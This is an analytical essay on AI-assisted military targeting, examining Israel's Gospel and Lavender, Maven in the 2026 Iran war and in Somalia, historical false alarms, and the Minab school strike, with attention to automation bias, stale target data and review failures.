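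Camouflage makes the map unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Suppose an enemy has 60 vehicles in the open and 40 under nets, and the software finds 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The map will show 54 vehicles in the open and 8 under nets, so netted vehicles will make up about 13 percent of those on the map, although their true share is 40 percent. If the enemy hides its reserves most carefully, a staff that treats the map as a fair sample will especially underestimate the reserves. Adding more drones of the same kind may put more vehicles on the map without correcting this bias.

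### Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings and other sites for attack, and one called Lavender to propose people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel could produce 100 a day. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, but the comparison does not include an error rate for either method.

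The main allegations about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation in *+972 Magazine* by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers. According to Abraham, Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage it identified 37,000 potential targets. One officer, whose account Airwars repeats, said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like no more than "a stamp of approval". Abraham wrote that officers mainly checked whether the person was a man, although they knew about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

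The 10 percent error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would be wrongly identified. The check is informative only if the checkers had better evidence than the software did. If both relied on the same phone records, the checkers could have made the same mistakes as the software.

The officer also reported reviewing dozens of names a day. Reviewing 60 names at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, whereas an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each name. The number of names alone therefore doesn't explain such short reviews. The officer may have had other duties, been under pressure to finish quickly, or believed that checking added nothing.

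The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify members of armed groups or predict who belonged to one. In a statement to *The Guardian*, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people whom forces could attack. The military's directives required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

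*The Guardian* later published footage of a 2023 talk in which a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that began with known members of a group and ranked other people by how closely they resembled them. This conflicts with the military's claim that it used no AI to find such people. But the colonel also said that intelligence officers made the decisions, which agrees with the military's account. The talk took place before the war, so it can't show how carefully officers reviewed names during the war.

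Both accounts may also be true, since a directive can require an independent examination while some officers spend 20 seconds on it. Even if the six officers described their own units truthfully, their accounts don't establish what every unit did. The military could settle much of this by publishing how long reviews took and how many names reviewers rejected. For example, if 10 of every 100 names were wrong and reviewers rejected only one, they caught at most a tenth of the errors.

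The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contrasts the military's argument that AI improves precision with the rise in civilian deaths, but does not treat AI as the only cause. The death toll alone can't show whether AI identifies targets accurately, because it combines deaths with different causes. Software may correctly identify a fighter whom a commander then attacks at home with his family, which would be a consequence of the rules on civilian harm. It may also identify the wrong man, which would be a failure of orientation.

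### The 2026 war on Iran

US forces began Operation Epic Fury, their campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026. Maven combined radar, imagery and communications data into one picture, and people had to approve the targets. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and estimates that they struck 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day. The table compares these figures with the totals officials announced.

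| Date | Total US targets struck | Average per day since previous total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of day 1 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| End of day 4 | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| March 11 | More than 5,500 | About 440 |
| March 31 | 11,000 | About 275 |
| April 6 | More than 13,000 | About 330 |

The totals are rounded, so the averages are approximate, but the first day clearly stands out. CSIS explains that forces were working from a target list CENTCOM had built over a long time. The campaign's most impressive figure therefore reflects interpretation that people had largely done before the war, with or without AI.

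The pace afterward depended on many things. Expensive long-range missiles were scarce at first. Once American aircraft could fly safely over much of Iran, they could use cheaper bombs. But aircraft still needed maintenance, and crews needed rest. CSIS thinks the original target list was also running out, and that staffs needed time to identify new targets, confirm them and plan the attacks. If so, orientation remained slow enough to limit the campaign even with AI.

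Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on March 11 that AI tools could cut processes that once took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. He didn't say which processes he meant, and DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no specific system. His claim is easy to believe for searching millions of pages or collecting every report about one site. It can't apply to the whole OODA loop, because the planning cycle for air missions alone still takes 72 hours.

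Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose. Hudson writes in a commentary on Maven that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Neither claim shows what the software contributed. A strike may count as AI-supported because a model found the target or chose the weapon, or perhaps because staff tracked the mission on Maven's map.

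Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software vendor Palantir, said that planners of the 2003 Iraq war needed 50 to 100 people and six months to prepare about 1,000 targets. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, he concluded that the technology made American troops 50 times more productive than the adversary.

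His figures don't produce that number. Fifty to 100 people working for 26 weeks supply 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks, or 1.3 to 2.6 per target. One person preparing 2,000 targets in two weeks spends 0.001 person-weeks on each, which would be a productivity gain of 1,300 to 2,600 times over 2003. That gain wouldn't measure how productive Iranian planners were. At that pace, someone working 12 hours a day for 14 days would have about five minutes per target, which would leave very little time for judgment.

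More likely, the one person finished or updated work that many others had already done. CENTCOM's long-standing list supports this explanation, because Sankar's count leaves out the analysts who built it. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Outsiders therefore have the productivity claim but no figures on how often Maven's picture was wrong.

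### Somalia before and after Maven arrived

The closest test of Maven's effect on civilians comes from Somalia, where the US military began using its algorithms at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi's version in The Intercept, likewise reports no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate.

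Airwars records alleged American strikes and uses the lowest documented number of civilian deaths. The counts below are The Intercept's, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
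| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes, and about 19 from the higher death rate per strike.

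Even the increase in harm per strike is uncertain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The samples are also too small to rule out a benefit with confidence. If Maven had halved the share of strikes that harmed civilians, a standard statistical test would have detected the improvement only about a third of the time.

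Other changes make it even harder to draw a causal conclusion. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians, and the new policy loosened those rules. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. The Intercept acknowledges all of these changes.

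American strikes in Somalia began to escalate before Maven arrived. Geographical Imaginations' *Killing cities* cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count in which they doubled in 2017. The "before" period therefore mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. It would be better to compare strikes before and after Maven's arrival, starting in 2017 after the rules changed. This would keep the rules roughly constant but leave only a few months of strikes in the "before" group.

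Strike counts from later years also suggest that policy determined the number of strikes. According to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia*, the United States carried out 219 strikes there during Trump's first term, 51 during Joe Biden's presidency and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven existed and improved throughout Biden's presidency, yet strikes fell by about three quarters. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations that also links civilian harm to the rules for authorizing strikes. But the investigation used Airwars' data, so it isn't an independent check on the counts.

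Some of the apparent increase in the counts could come from better recording, if Airwars searched more thoroughly from 2019 onward. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Official figures are not a good alternative. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as late as February 2020, US Africa Command accepted responsibility for only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of airstrikes and raids in Somalia.

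A more basic problem with the comparison is that nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 later strikes used Maven. If the software halved the risk to civilians but contributed to only a quarter of the strikes, the share that harmed civilians would fall from 14.3 to 12.5 percent, which would be almost impossible to detect in these data. Maven's contribution may have been small, since Manson found that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first algorithms because the markings flickered.

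The models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Manson reports that the first generation was still less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

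Supporters of Maven promised that it would protect civilians, but the investigation's Somali data show no sign that it did. The data don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and they reveal little about the much better software of 2026.

### The vehicle near Barisha

A case from Syria shows more clearly how better observation can lead to harm. On the night of October 26–27, 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

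Airwars and The Intercept connect this detection to a vehicle about 300 meters away that was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. The strike killed two of them, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by the strike. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released its results.

If the survivor's account is right, Maven did its part of the observe stage correctly by detecting a vehicle that people had missed. The mistake was in concluding that the people inside were a threat, though without the detection the commander might never have noticed them. Both articles call this an "AI-powered attack", which is misleading because nothing in the account indicates that Maven identified the occupants or recommended the strike.

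A commander in the middle of a raid could reasonably fear that a vehicle approaching at night was bringing reinforcements. The warning may also have seemed more significant because it appeared suddenly as a symbol on a screen, although most vehicles on an ordinary road belong to people going about their business. The software had shown the commander that a vehicle was there, but the decision depended on who was in it and why they were on that road.

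The same gap appeared in an April 2018 U.S. strike near El Buur, Somalia, in which AI had no known role. The military announced that it had killed five terrorists, but the dead included a woman and her four-year-old daughter. Analysts had disagreed about who was in the targeted vehicle and felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible, according to the military review described in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023). They had already found the vehicle, so a better detector would not have resolved their disagreement, and a faster one might have left them less time to settle it.

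### Why strike counts measure neither understanding nor success

Strike totals are the most common evidence for AI's value in these wars, partly because they are easy to publish, but some are counts of bombs and others are counts of strikes or targets. In the first days of the war on Iran, the Israeli military announced more than 5,000 bombs and, a day later, 2,500 strikes. It had also announced 500 targets in a single day. Airwars assumed that this rate continued and estimated about 2,000 targets in the first four days. These three totals describe nearly the same operations, so an official who wants to stress scale can choose the largest.

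A count of targets also makes no distinction between correct identifications and mistakes, and it leaves out decisions not to attack. Suppose software shows a staff the bedding on a column of trucks, and the staff realizes that families are leaving a town and does not attack. The staff understands the situation better, but a headquarters that judged its software by the number of targets struck would count this as a loss.

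Success has to be measured by what the enemy can still do. Heinrichs writes in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* that CENTCOM put the fall in Iranian missile and drone launches at more than 90 percent by March 25. This is much better evidence of military effect than a count of 13,000 targets, but it doesn't show that AI caused the effect. CSIS suggests that damage to Iran's chain of command may have contributed, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining weapons. A staff that mistakes saved missiles for destroyed ones will underestimate what the enemy can still do, however many launch sites it has hit.

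In Somalia, by contrast, strikes rose and the enemy remained strong. After strikes escalated in 2017, al-Shabaab, the armed group most of them targeted, carried out nearly 900 attacks on civilians in under three years, according to Somaliland Current. The group came within 40 kilometers of the capital, Mogadishu, in 2025. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* reported in June 2026 that some analysts called the war a strategic stalemate that airstrikes had failed to break.

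A command could measure its understanding directly by recording, before each strike, who it believes is present and what they are doing, then checking those records against later evidence. It would have to do the same for a random sample of the objects its staff dismissed to learn how often it overlooked valid targets, because the strike records would only show how often it attacked the wrong people. Each record would also need to show which software the staff used and what they believed before seeing its output, so that investigators could tell whether the software corrected a mistake or introduced one.

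## Investigations of false alarms and mistaken attacks

After some failures, investigators could compare what the software displayed, what its users believed and what was really there. The table gives this comparison for four cases.

| Case | The machine's picture | Where the error lay | What people did with the picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | Five American missiles in flight | The satellite warning system | An officer doubted the warning and reported a false alarm |
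| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An unidentified aircraft, climbing | The crew's interpretation | The crew misread the data and shot down an airliner |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Friendly aircraft classified as enemy missiles | The classification software | Crews acted on the wrong label |
| Minab, 2026 | A school listed as a naval facility | An outdated database entry | Successive reviewers accepted the entry |

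### A false alarm, an airliner and two friendly aircraft

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) tells the story largely from the recollections of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Petrov told his superiors that it was false. He knew the system was new and unreliable, expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and had no confirmation from other sensors. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

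Petrov later described his decision to report the warning as a false alarm as little better than a guess, but a calculation supports it. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, a warning would mean only about a 1 percent chance that missiles were coming. The fact that he was right is weaker evidence of good judgment, because an officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night.

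On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to identify it. These findings don't support the common account that Aegis had identified an airliner and the crew ignored it.

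The crew of the USS Vincennes decided that Iran Air Flight 655 was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator reported a military code, which the investigators thought had probably come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and fighters shared. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. Others told the captain that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although the recorded data showed it climbing throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. He thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

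The software was at fault when American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aviators. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's flight path had matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Those criteria covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might fire. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned.

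A US Defense Science Board task force later noted that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software, in a war with roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, if the software recognized every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half of the missiles it reported would be friendly aircraft.

People were involved in all three cases, so their presence alone doesn't explain why only Petrov avoided disaster. He had specific reasons to doubt the warning and somewhere else to look for confirmation, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and almost no other information. The people who reviewed the target at Minab had days, and they could have learned from public information online that it was a school.

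### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of a neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. Children were at school because the Iranian school week starts on Saturday. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, staff had heard about bombs falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children.

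A preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were responsible, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. Outsiders know its findings mainly through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and the Associated Press. Bloomberg's fullest reconstruction, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), draws on officials directly involved in the investigation. These officials are well placed to know, but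 they chose what to reveal. Many other articles repeat Bloomberg's account, so treating them as confirmation would again count the same evidence twice.

Death tolls differ:

- Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths after identifying victims by name. They included 123 children, and Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168.
- Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).
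- Iranian state media have reported 168 deaths. The Associated Press gives this as the total, but CNN gives it as the number of children, with 14 adults in addition.

Airwars' count is the best-supported minimum because it is based on names. The number of missiles is also uncertain. Bloomberg's sources say two hit the building and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes.

### How the school stayed on the target list

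Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* describes a new wall from about 2017, a watchtower that had disappeared, and pink and blue murals visible from space. A 2018 image also shows a soccer pitch and play markings. Online maps labeled the building as a school, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents how easy the school was to find online.

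The US targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An earlier Bloomberg article in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), explained why. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official source for target lists and lists of protected sites. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

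The observation was correct, and one analyst had drawn the right conclusion from it. But the organization as a whole had no reliable way to revise its view of the site and, in Boyd's terms, had not reoriented.

Old imagery probably doesn't explain the whole mistake. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images, as Bloomberg noted in June. Images from about 2019 should already have shown the separate entrance and the playground. If the Times is right, someone could have spotted the school in them, but only by looking for signs that the military label was wrong.

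The military's target-development platform also gave officers more general alerts that information needed re-checking, according to a CNN report summarized in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. Updating mobile sites first helps keep locations current, but it can leave a change in a building's use unnoticed because the building's coordinates remain accurate.

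Suppose one military site in 1,000 passes to civilian use each year. After ten years without updates, a list of 1,000 sites will contain about ten that are no longer military. An alert based only on a record's age will appear on all 1,000 records, so it will not help anyone find those ten. A commander can delay the whole operation or ignore the alert. An alert that a site had gained a separate entrance and a playground would have been much harder to dismiss.

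After negotiations with Iran collapsed, staffs had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting. Staffs had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The IRGC's naval division was a high priority, and the Minab site entered Maven with its old classification and became a recommended target for the first day.

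The site then passed through further reviews, which traditionally involve imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders, among others. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. But the reviewers all relied on that classification, so a lawyer could correctly judge that US forces may attack an IRGC naval facility and still approve an attack on a school.

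Suppose a mistaken target goes through five reviews and each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of noticing the error. All five will miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵) if they look for evidence independently. But if they all read the same database entry, and the entry contains no sign of the school, they will miss it every time, and so would any additional reviewer who read that entry.

Target vetting is meant to catch such errors by checking that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Officials look at new imagery and at any disagreements about what the target is. A separate step, target validation, checks whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. Vetting is optional under the doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign.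 CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

A quick check of every target would have been feasible. If one person needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent image and search for it online, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. A full update takes far longer. When the United States began updating several thousand outdated North Korean targets in 2017, the critical updates took more than a year. But staff could have found the website of the school in the Minab building without updating the entire target file.

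A team that specializes in preventing civilian harm might also have found the school. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the teams, and Bloomberg and CNN report that CENTCOM's fell from ten people to one. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) puts the original staff at 16. A CENTCOM spokesman denied that only one person was assigned to the work but gave no number, and Straight Arrow News says the command later refilled a few posts.

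No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. They couldn't say whether a review would have exposed the error. But CENTCOM's leaders had warned in early 2025 that shrinking the program would increase the risk of "target misidentification", according to a memo that ProPublica reviewed. That warning carries some weight because they gave it a year before the strike, so they weren't trying to explain the error after the fact.

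### What Maven contributed

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. These staff expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why they expected this. A missing warning is evidence that a record is sound only if the software checks for such problems. If the staff took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound, they made an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the aircraft experiments couldn't measure.

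A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect something different from what the contract says.

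These statements are consistent with the investigators' account. Maven may have worked as the contract required while its users believed it did more. In that case, the failure lay in how the command introduced the system, because someone should have told the staff which checks the software performed and which were still their job. Palantir could also have helped prevent the misunderstanding, for instance by displaying the date of the last review beside every target.

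*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the error on the people who gather intelligence and analyze images for target lists, not on AI. A week earlier, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error was more likely.

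Both articles are right about where the mistake began. The site was labeled as military before Maven existed, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a recognition model mistook the school for a base. But the articles appeared in March, before the general submitted the investigation's report, and they mostly concern how the wrong entry arose. Bloomberg's later sources explain why nobody caught it. People may be to blame for the entry even if reliance on software is to blame for part of what followed.

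Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a web search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. The argument about searching is convincing, but the one about images needs more caution, since even the best model in the *EarthRecord* test got about one in ten questions wrong on changes visible from space. Albergotti also says that reviewers would normally have requested a computer comparison of images only after noticing an anomaly, and a check requested that way can't help with a target that nobody suspects.

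CNN's report complicates Bloomberg's, because if the databases displayed alerts about old intelligence and commanders overrode them, then some software did warn its users. Both reports could be accurate, since the people who saw the alerts may not have been the people who trusted Maven to provide them. More warnings would help the staff who never received any, but commanders who are willing to override warnings need a rule that stops them or a reason to slow down.

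### What would have happened without the software

The United States had already made a similar mistake without AI. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military supply headquarters, that none of the databases they checked had the embassy's correct address, and that no review caught either mistake. These human reviews failed at a time when staffs prepared far fewer targets than they do now.

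A staff working by hand in 2026 would have started with the same entry for Minab. The IRGC navy was a high priority, so the site might well have made even a much shorter list. The school therefore wouldn't necessarily have been safe without Maven.

The software probably increased the number of old entries the military could act on at once. At the same error rate, a staff that prepares three times as many targets will attack three times as many wrong sites. If the larger output leads reviewers to skip checks, the error rate will rise too.

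But a staff without Maven could not have relied on it to find stale records. Some members might have checked for them, or they might have been too busy assembling the list. Nobody can settle this from the published accounts. The most reasonable estimate is that the strike could easily have happened without AI, but that the way the command used AI removed some chances to prevent it.

Once a person's mistake enters an authoritative database, every user receives the same error, just as they would from a faulty model. Minab also weakens the common contrast between human mistakes, which are supposed to be scattered because different people get different things wrong, and a faulty model's mistakes, which recur wherever it runs. The Patriot crews had the same practical problem with a wrong label from software as the Minab reviewers had with one from an old file.

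### Changes since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify the target. This is a sensible design because it tests the existing interpretation instead of adding support for it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

This is the only public evidence that any of the remedies works, and it is limited. The person didn't give the number of anomalies, targets checked or false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags eight of those along with 5 percent of the 990 sound ones. Reviewers would receive about 58 flags, of which only eight would be real errors. At half an hour each, checking them would take 29 hours, which is little time to spend to avoid eight mistaken attacks. But the software would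 miss two wrong targets, and staff might examine those less carefully because it hadn't flagged them.

A proper test would include many sites whose use has changed and many whose use has not. The developers would have to exclude Minab because they already know the answer. Testers would count missed schools and hospitals as well as false alarms, then check whether reviewers acted on the correct flags.

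Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing target lists with public sources such as Google Maps, and in June the Pentagon introduced a similar effort that uses AI agents. Such a check would very likely have flagged the Minab school. However, an enemy could protect a real base by labeling it a school online, so a person should review any match before the target is removed from the list. Treating the lack of a match as evidence that a site is not civilian would be even more dangerous, since many small schools and clinics have no online listing.

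Linking the databases would fix the most obvious gap. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two systems in which analysts record remarks about images have historically had no connection to MIDB. The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the updating, but the change is years behind schedule. Under doctrine revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source, and the targeting community is not supposed to rely on local databases.

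A link would have delivered the 2019 remark to the right database, but someone would still have had to act on it. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for reporting a concern about a target and for reviewing the target afterward. A useful rule would suspend a target from the moment an analyst questions its identity until a named person resolves the doubt. This would cause some delay to valid targets, particularly if analysts raised many weak objections.

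If target vetting were compulsory, commanders could no longer skip it. The rule would need to require evidence from outside the original entry, such as a recent image, or reviewers could satisfy it by rereading the entry. It should also require a record of how many targets each review rejects. If reviewers reject none of 1,000 targets, either the list is extremely accurate or they aren't checking it properly. No published trial compares compulsory vetting with the present system.

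The Pentagon may also restore some of its civilian-harm staff. In April, its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a program with 70 full-time staff, compared with just under 200 before the cuts, and ProPublica reports that the commanders endorsed the idea. More staff would help only if planners involved them early. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cite an inspector general's finding that hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had slowed the program even before Hegseth's cuts.

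In a memo of May 26, Cooper told his forces that the duty to protect civilians applied to "every target nomination", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). In October, CENTCOM also held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. Neither measure specifies what an officer should do when a record is ten years old and the attack is planned for the next day.

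Boyd's observation stage includes the results of one's own actions, and the US military has been slow to share these results even internally. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the information.

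Twenty-five senators demanded the complete report on the Iran school strike and a prevention plan by July 20, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).
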